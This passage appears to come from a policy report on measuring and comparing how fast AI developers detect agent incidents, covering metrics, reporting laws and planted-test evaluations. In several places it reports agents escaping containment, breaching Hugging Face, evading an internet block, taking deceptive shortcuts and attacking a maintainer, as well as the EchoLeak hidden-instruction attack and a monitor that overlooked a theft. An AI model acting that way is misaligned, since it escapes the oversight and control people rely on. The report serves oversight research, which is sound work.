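For agents, near misses look the most promising. Nash describes one at GitLab in 2019, when an engineer noticed that a database server in a test environment couldn't reconnect after a restart. The team discovered that a security certificate had expired, that someone had lost the key needed to renew it, and that any break in the live system's connections would have locked out services across the fleet. They found the problem before it caused an outage, so there was no duration to average. On 8 May, an OpenAI agent similarly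 tried and failed to get past the internet block. A close look at that attempt might have exposed the weakness two months before agents reached Hugging Face.

Each of the four measures has some of the same problems as duration. CSO reports VOID's own warnings that service-level objectives cover only past performance and miss whatever doesn't affect users, and that near misses are hard to define. For example, it is unclear whether a month of unnoticed backup failures counts as an incident. Setting a target for the share of planted tests found within an hour turns that measure into a service-level objective, which people can meet by planting easier tests. More people on an incident may mean confusion or thoroughness. Managers can raise attendance at review meetings by making it compulsory.

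For *The Oversight Fallacy*, a qualitative study, Passi and Singh (2026) observed a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on everyday research tasks. Some agents appeared to finish a task, and only a closer look showed that they had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. Such a failure sets off no alert, so it has no detection time until somebody checks the method. Passi and Singh conclude that people can intervene in time only if they already know enough about the agent, can see enough of what it does, and have enough control over it. They also argue that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee, because people grow complacent.

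The case for summary numbers is practical. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, and no board or regulator can read all their work. Close study is also expensive. The review of the Hugging Face incident by METR and Redwood Research grew from two planned days on site to six, and the AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000, according to *Embedded Assessments*. Nash accepts that people "up the chain" may need a slide with numbers, and would put coordination costs on it. In *Going beyond MTTx and measuring “good” incident management*, Evans (2025), whose company sells incident software, suggests measuring the time until someone actively takes up an incident and the frequency of updates. These measures describe how well people work together once they know about a problem, so they would not help with the two incidents in the log that were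 detected slowly.

To decide what to study, the engineers at Azure counted the outages that missed their detection target and had no repair task attached, although one was required. The count revealed teams whose repair backlog looked healthy even though their investigations were too shallow to produce any repairs. This method relied on the time measurements that Nash and Allspaw distrust.

Some of the objections to duration carry little weight for planted tests, because the start time is exact, everyone uses the same definition of an incident, and the tester can choose incidents of comparable seriousness. But a latency still doesn't show why detection took that long. With 20 tests, a reader can easily use the latencies to choose which incidents to study. The two slowest account for 98% of the undetected time, and studying them would show that both happened where no monitor was running.

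| Measure | Value in the example | What it hides | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of incidents found | 41 hours | The open incident | Stop looking for old incidents |
| Median | 5 minutes | The slower half | Add easy tests |
| Found within an hour | 80% | How late the rest were | Choose the deadline afterwards |
| Stopped before harm, if staff need 90 minutes | 20% | How bad the harm would have been | Assume that harm takes longer |
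| 90th percentile | 1 day, with no upper limit | The slowest tenth | Report the 90th because the 95th is 30 days |
| Detection curve | 60% at 5 minutes, 95% at 90 days | Harm, and what staff did next | End the chart at 24 hours |
| Restricted mean, 30-day limit | 3.1 days | Differences beyond 30 days | Shorten the limit |
| Total undetected time | 122 days and rising | How many agents were involved | Run fewer tests, or merge incidents |
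| Longest open case | 90 days and rising | All the other cases | Close it just before reporting |
| Average of the worst tenth | At least 60 days | Its own instability | Add quick cases until the slow ones are a smaller share |
| Activity monitored | 80% | Whether the monitor recognises trouble | Leave risky platforms out of the denominator |
| Monitor recall on planted tests | 80% | Kinds of incident nobody thought to plant | Plant tests that match the monitor's rules |
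| False-positive rate | 2% | The number of false alarms a day | Test on unusually simple harmless runs |
| Who found it | Monitors 16, people 3, nobody 1 | How long each took | Credit the monitor after a complaint |
| Alerts that led to action | 39% | Whether the action was right | Count opening a ticket as action |
| Close study of incidents | No number | How common the problem is | Choose which incidents to study |

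## Whether these measures allow comparison between AI developers

Suppose one AI developer reports that it finds 80% of incidents within an hour, and another reports 60%. The figures are comparable only if both developers count the same kinds of event, start the clock at the same point and look equally hard. Software companies have had this problem for years. Datadog's *What Is MTTR?*, a guide from a company that sells monitoring tools, warns that comparisons between companies usually involve different measurements and advises teams to compare their MTTR with their own past figures instead.

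### What has to match

Developers need a common definition of an incident for their averages to be comparable. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents has an AI-generated entry on the OpenAI agents, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches*. It lists breaches at Hugging Face and another company, Modal, but classifies the event as a "hazard" rather than an incident because it finds no sign of actual harm. A developer that used the same rule would leave the case out of its average. One that counted every unauthorised action would include it, along with perhaps thousands of forbidden commands that its monitors caught within seconds, which would lower the average.

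To compare latencies, developers also have to measure them from the same starting point. The latency of the Hugging Face incident is 11 days counted from 8 July and 68 days counted from 12 May, and a developer could defend either figure.

The amount and kind of agent activity also affect the comparison. Ten incidents in a million agent sessions are a worse record than ten in a hundred million. Agents that take hacking tests with their safeguards switched off will probably cause more incidents than agents that summarise documents. A monitor that reads finished transcripts will also reach a five-minute session sooner than a 34-hour one.

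Search effort affects both the number of incidents a developer finds and their latencies. As the earlier example of two developers with the same 100 incidents showed, the one that finds more of the difficult cases can have the longer mean. How long a developer keeps its logs also limits what it can find. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a usage policy violation. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements to normally store nothing. A developer that deletes its logs after 30 days can never discover a 58-day-old incident by searching them. A competitor that keeps logs for a year might report a much longer mean latency even if its monitors were equally good.

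Developers differ in how much they disclose. Most of the publicly documented cases in METR's catalogue come from Anthropic's own reports, so a ranking based on the catalogue would penalise Anthropic for publishing them.

### Faster in every severity class and slower overall

Even two developers that agree on all of this can get misleading totals if their incidents differ in severity. Suppose each detects 100 incidents in a year:

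| Severity | A: incidents | A: mean latency | B: incidents | B: mean latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 40 | 10 min | 90 | 20 min |
| Serious | 40 | 5 h | 9 | 10 h |
| Severe | 20 | 4 days | 1 | 8 days |
| All | 100 | 21 h 16 min | 100 | 3 h 7 min |

A detects incidents twice as fast as B in every class, but its overall mean latency is almost seven times B's because 20 of its incidents are severe and only one of B's is. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The median and the share of incidents found within an hour can reverse in the same way. If every incident took the average time for its class, A's median would be 5 hours and B's 20 minutes, and A would find 40% of its incidents within an hour, compared with 90% for B.

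Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they compare death rates in countries with younger and older populations. They solve it with direct standardisation, which applies each country's death rate at each age to the same mix of ages. The two developers together had 130 minor, 49 serious and 21 severe incidents. If each developer had that mix, A's mean detection latency would be 11.4 hours and B's would be 22.8 hours.

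Standardisation corrects for the mix of incidents but leaves the figures just as uncertain. B's average for severe incidents comes from a single case, which accounts for 88% of its standardised mean. Both developers must also grade severity in the same way. If A took a day to find a serious incident, regrading that incident as severe would lower A's average in both classes, because a day is longer than its average for serious incidents and shorter than its average for severe ones.

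### What the reporting rules require

Regulators could impose common definitions and dates. Three sets of rules for the most capable AI models already cover incident reports: the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025; GPAI means general-purpose AI); California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full; and New York's RAISE Act, whose reporting rules take effect on 1 January 2027 and are in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026).

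| Rules | Clock starts when the developer | Time allowed | Dates in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Start and end of the incident |
| SB 53 | Discovers the incident | 15 days | Date of the incident |
| RAISE Act | Determines that an incident occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | 72 hours | Date of the incident |

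Both state laws shorten the limit to 24 hours if the developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury. None of the time limits runs from the start of the incident, so a developer that took eight months to discover an incident and reported it to California two weeks later would have met the deadline.

New York's wording is the strictest about awareness, because the 72-hour period can start before anyone at the company has reached a conclusion. It may already have started if staff have the facts but fail to understand them, as may happen between detection and recognition.

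None of the three requires the date of detection, so the reports don't give detection latency. A regulator can still estimate it from the date the report arrives. If the developer met the deadline, its latency was at most the time from onset to the report, and at least that time minus the days allowed. For a report that arrives 100 days after onset, the latency would be 85 to 100 days under SB 53, 97 to 100 under the RAISE Act and 95 to 100 for a cybersecurity breach under the EU code. For a report that arrives 12 days after onset, California could conclude only that the latency was between zero and 12 days. These estimates assume that the "date of the incident" means the onset, which neither state law specifies. If a later investigation finds an earlier onset, both laws allow the developer to amend its report but don't require it to.

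The public will learn less from incident reports than regulators will. California and New York exempt the reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymised, aggregated information, starting in 2027 and 2028 respectively. Under the EU code, reports go to the EU's AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities, but the code does not require them to be published.

The rules also cover different events. Three of SB 53's four kinds of "critical safety incident" involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. The Hugging Face break-in could qualify only under the fourth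 kind, and that is debatable. The EU code lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches, so the same break-in might have to be reported in the EU but not in California. The code is voluntary, and the law firm Latham & Watkins writes in *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* that the code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents.

A regulator could calculate detection latency directly from the European Commission's draft template, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), which has separate fields for the date of the incident, the date and time of detection, the date when the company realised that it had to report, and the date of the report. But this template is meant for systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, not for general-purpose models. The Commission published a separate template for general-purpose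 models in November 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025), that template follows the code's list of required information.

### Escalation criteria and agent logs

A common definition would help only if it captured the incidents that matter. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, drew up eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. The criteria cover:

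- whether AI helped cause the incident
- whether an exclusion applies, for example for military use
- whether it needs immediate escalation, as when a developer loses control of a model
- whether it shares a root cause with earlier incidents
- what kind of harm it did, and how severe
- whether it spreads across borders
- whether it does irreversible harm across borders
- whether it was a near miss that revealed a wider weakness

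They applied these criteria to ten incidents and classified five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". In one of the alerts, a coding agent had researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who rejected its code.

They also identify four weaknesses in current rules, each of which would distort a comparison of developers. One is that most rules require confirmed harm, but a developer may detect the theft of a model's weights without ever learning what the thief did with them. Another is that rules assess incidents one at a time. At its peak, the chatbot Grok's image generator produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. Each image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, but together they rate 4 or 5. One developer might report a case like this as a single severe incident and another as thousands of minor ones.

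Some legal thresholds, such as an infringement of fundamental rights, are too vague to test against a developer's data, while SB 53's thresholds are precise but very high. The EU's rules for financial companies are a possible compromise, with measurable thresholds such as 100,000 affected clients or a disruption of more than 24 hours. They also require companies to combine incidents that share a root cause.

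The fourth weakness is that rules assume an incident has a beginning. OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Harm of this kind has no beginning, so it has no detection latency. Gomez and colleagues suggest that regulators monitor its rate and respond to abnormal increases, as banks do with fraud losses.

These conclusions about the law come mostly from reading it, because the ten incidents tested the researchers' own criteria rather than the law. Some of the results also depended on judgement. The Grok images and the psychological harm both came out as "escalate", although neither reached level 4, which the severity criterion requires, in any category of harm. Two developers grading their own incidents could easily disagree by more than that shortfall.

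Gomez and colleagues rejected detection latency as a criterion, arguing that it is a property of the monitoring and not of the incident. That makes sense for deciding whether other countries need to help. But latency also depends on the incident, since the same monitor will find a crude theft sooner than a well-hidden one.

Ezell and colleagues focus more on finding causes. They want reports on agent incidents to include redacted activity logs, the exact version of the model and system, the settings needed to replay the run, and a description of the agent's tools. Developers would keep the full logs, including the model's reasoning and actions, with timestamps and anonymised user and session identifiers, and give investigators access on request. One of their examples is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions.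 Public notices explained what the flaw allowed, but without the logs outsiders couldn't tell exactly why the agent followed the hidden instructions.

Such logs would often record the time of an agent's first unauthorised action to the second. The time when someone noticed it is in the monitor's alerts and the staff's messages, so an investigator would need those records as well as the logs to calculate a latency.

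### Which measures can be compared

No latency measure is a sound basis for ranking developers if it comes from their own incident records. Better statistics can reduce the effect of a few long cases or correct for severity, but they can't add the incidents that one developer never found. The comparison becomes much fairer if every developer faces the same planted tests:

| Measure | From each developer's own incidents | From common planted tests |
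|---|---|---|
| Mean of incidents found | Misleading | Still leaves out the misses |
| Median | Depends on the mix of incidents | Fair, but only for typical speed |
| Share found by a deadline | Leaves out incidents nobody found | Good, if the evaluator sets the deadline in advance |
| Detection curve | Leaves out incidents nobody found | Best, because readers can choose their own deadline |
| Restricted mean | Leaves out incidents nobody found | Good, if all developers use the same limit |
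| Total undetected time | Needs adjusting for agent activity, and still leaves out incidents nobody found | Adds nothing to the restricted mean |
| Worst cases | Useful to study, not to rank | Too unstable to rank |
| False-positive rate | Depends on what the agents do | Fair, if the harmless runs are the same |

An overseer would also need each developer's coverage, calculated over the same platforms.

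### A common set of planted tests

An outside evaluator could plant the same 300 incidents at each developer and record when, if ever, someone or something detected them. If the true miss rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of no misses in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper limit on the miss rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

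With no misses in 300 tests, the limit is about 1%. With 30 tests it would be about 10%, and with 3,000 about 0.1%. With three misses in 300 tests, the limit would be about 2.6%.

Ranking developers takes more tests than showing that one of them is good. An evaluator needs about 430 tests per developer to have the usual 80% chance of distinguishing one that catches 95% of incidents from one that catches 90%, and about 2,300 per developer to distinguish 99% from 98%. Testing both developers on the same incidents can reduce these numbers, because the evaluator can then look only at the incidents that one caught and the other missed.

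The 1% limit applies only to incidents like those tested, and it depends heavily on the tests being independent. Suppose the 300 tests are 30 variations on each of ten scenarios, and a monitor that catches one variation always catches the rest. The evaluator then has only ten independent results, and the upper limit rises to 26%.

Test scenarios should reflect what agents do in practice. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), agents given hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or to appear to have completed them, but METR knew of none that had taken egregious steps towards long-term power outside artificial scenarios. A test set made up entirely of agents plotting to escape would therefore provide little information about the more common failures.

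The evaluator also has to keep the agent's behaviour the same across developers. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes experiments in which one model reviewed another's actions for signs of a second, unauthorised task. The reviewer's accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two models. If each developer's newest model played the misbehaving agent, the developer with the strongest model might face the hardest test. Replaying the same scripted actions for each developer avoids this problem, though a script can't respond when someone challenges it.

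Leakage is harder to prevent, because once an evaluator has run a test, the developer has a copy in its logs and can adjust its monitors to catch that incident next time. The evaluator therefore needs new incidents for every round and should plant them at all developers at about the same time. New incidents may be easier or harder than the old ones, so a developer's scores from different years are less comparable than the scores of different developers in the same year.

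A monitor that is itself a language model may also recognise a test. It might raise an alert because the planted passwords look fake, or ignore a theft because it concludes that nothing in the environment is real, as one of Anthropic's monitors did with the PyPI incident. The evaluator could check for the first error by including harmless runs that look equally artificial. If the monitor flags those too, it is probably reacting to the staging. To catch the second error, the evaluator would need to read the monitor's reasoning on the tests it missed.

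The main burden is probably people's time. At the last reported pace of about 50 flagged transcripts a week, 300 tests would occupy Anthropic's reviewers for six weeks. Spread over a year, they would take up about 12% of the reviewers' capacity, which is more reasonable but would still delay the review of some real alerts. The evaluator would also need extensive access to each company's systems.

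Developers have allowed something similar. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information than in earlier outside evaluations. METR had no template for the exercise and tentatively planned to repeat it in late 2026. The exercise assessed risk rather than comparing monitors, and a company might be less willing to cooperate if it expected to come last in a published ranking.

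### Whether to publish a league table

The case for publishing these measures is that nobody outside the developers can currently reward good detection. A customer choosing between two coding agents cannot tell which company would notice sooner if its agent went wrong. A public table would give a slow developer a commercial reason to hire more reviewers or extend its monitoring. Gomez and colleagues make a related argument for mandatory reporting, which is that for most kinds of AI incident, developers are almost the only ones who can see the danger before it causes harm, and they have the least incentive to report it.

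The same incentive makes a table of self-reported latencies dangerous, because the easiest ways for a developer to improve its score would be to stop searching old transcripts, delete logs sooner, merge several incidents into one or count only those that caused confirmed harm. Aviation encourages openness by investigating near misses without assigning blame. The European Commission has taken a small step in that direction by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, expresses doubt about whether this will hold in practice.

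A table based on common planted tests would remove most of these temptations, because the evaluator knows how many incidents there were. Developers would still have an incentive to prepare for the test. They would also have an incentive to set their monitors to flag almost everything, unless the table included false-positive rates. Small differences in score could easily be due to chance. If five developers would each catch 90% of incidents in the long run and each took 100 tests, the best and worst scores would typically differ by about 7 percentage points. An evaluator could avoid false precision by publishing each developer's detection curve with confidence intervals and ranking developers only where their results clearly differ.

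Publishing test results under the developers' names seems worthwhile, provided participation is compulsory or nearly so. Self-reported latencies are better left unranked, with the full records sent to a regulator that can check how hard each developer searched.

### A minimum set of fields

The table below lists the proposed contents of those records. The right-hand column shows which of the EU code, the two state laws and the Commission's draft template for high-risk systems already include each item in incident reports.

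| Proposed field | Already in |
|---|---|
| **For each incident** | |
| Earliest and latest possible time of onset, and the evidence for them | All four have a date, but none has a range with evidence |
| Time of detection, and who or what detected it | Draft template, for the time |
| Time of recognition | Draft template, approximately |
| Time of containment, or a note that the incident is still open | EU code and draft template, as an end date |
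| Number of agents and runs involved, and any related incidents | None |
| Actual and potential harm, on a common severity scale | EU code and draft template, for actual harm only |
| Whether it occurred in customer use, internal use, training or testing | State laws, for internal use only |
| Model and system version, tools and permissions | EU code and draft template, in part |
| Number of agent actions between onset and detection | None |
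| **For each reporting period** | |
| Number of agent sessions and actions, by type of use | None |
| Share of actions monitored, and how long logs are kept | None |
| Number of old transcripts searched, and the dates they cover | None |
| Results of planted tests, including misses and false alarms | None |

Recording an incident's onset as a range of dates would stop a developer from choosing the date that makes its detection look fastest. For the Hugging Face incident, the range based on OpenAI's account would run from 12 May, when an agent left the first message, to 8 July, when the events leading directly to the break-in began. A regulator could then calculate all developers' latencies from the earliest dates, repeat the calculation with the latest, and see whether their ranking changes.

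The fields for each reporting period matter as much as the dates. If a developer reports no incidents over 30 days old, those fields would show whether it searched a year of transcripts or deleted them all after a month.
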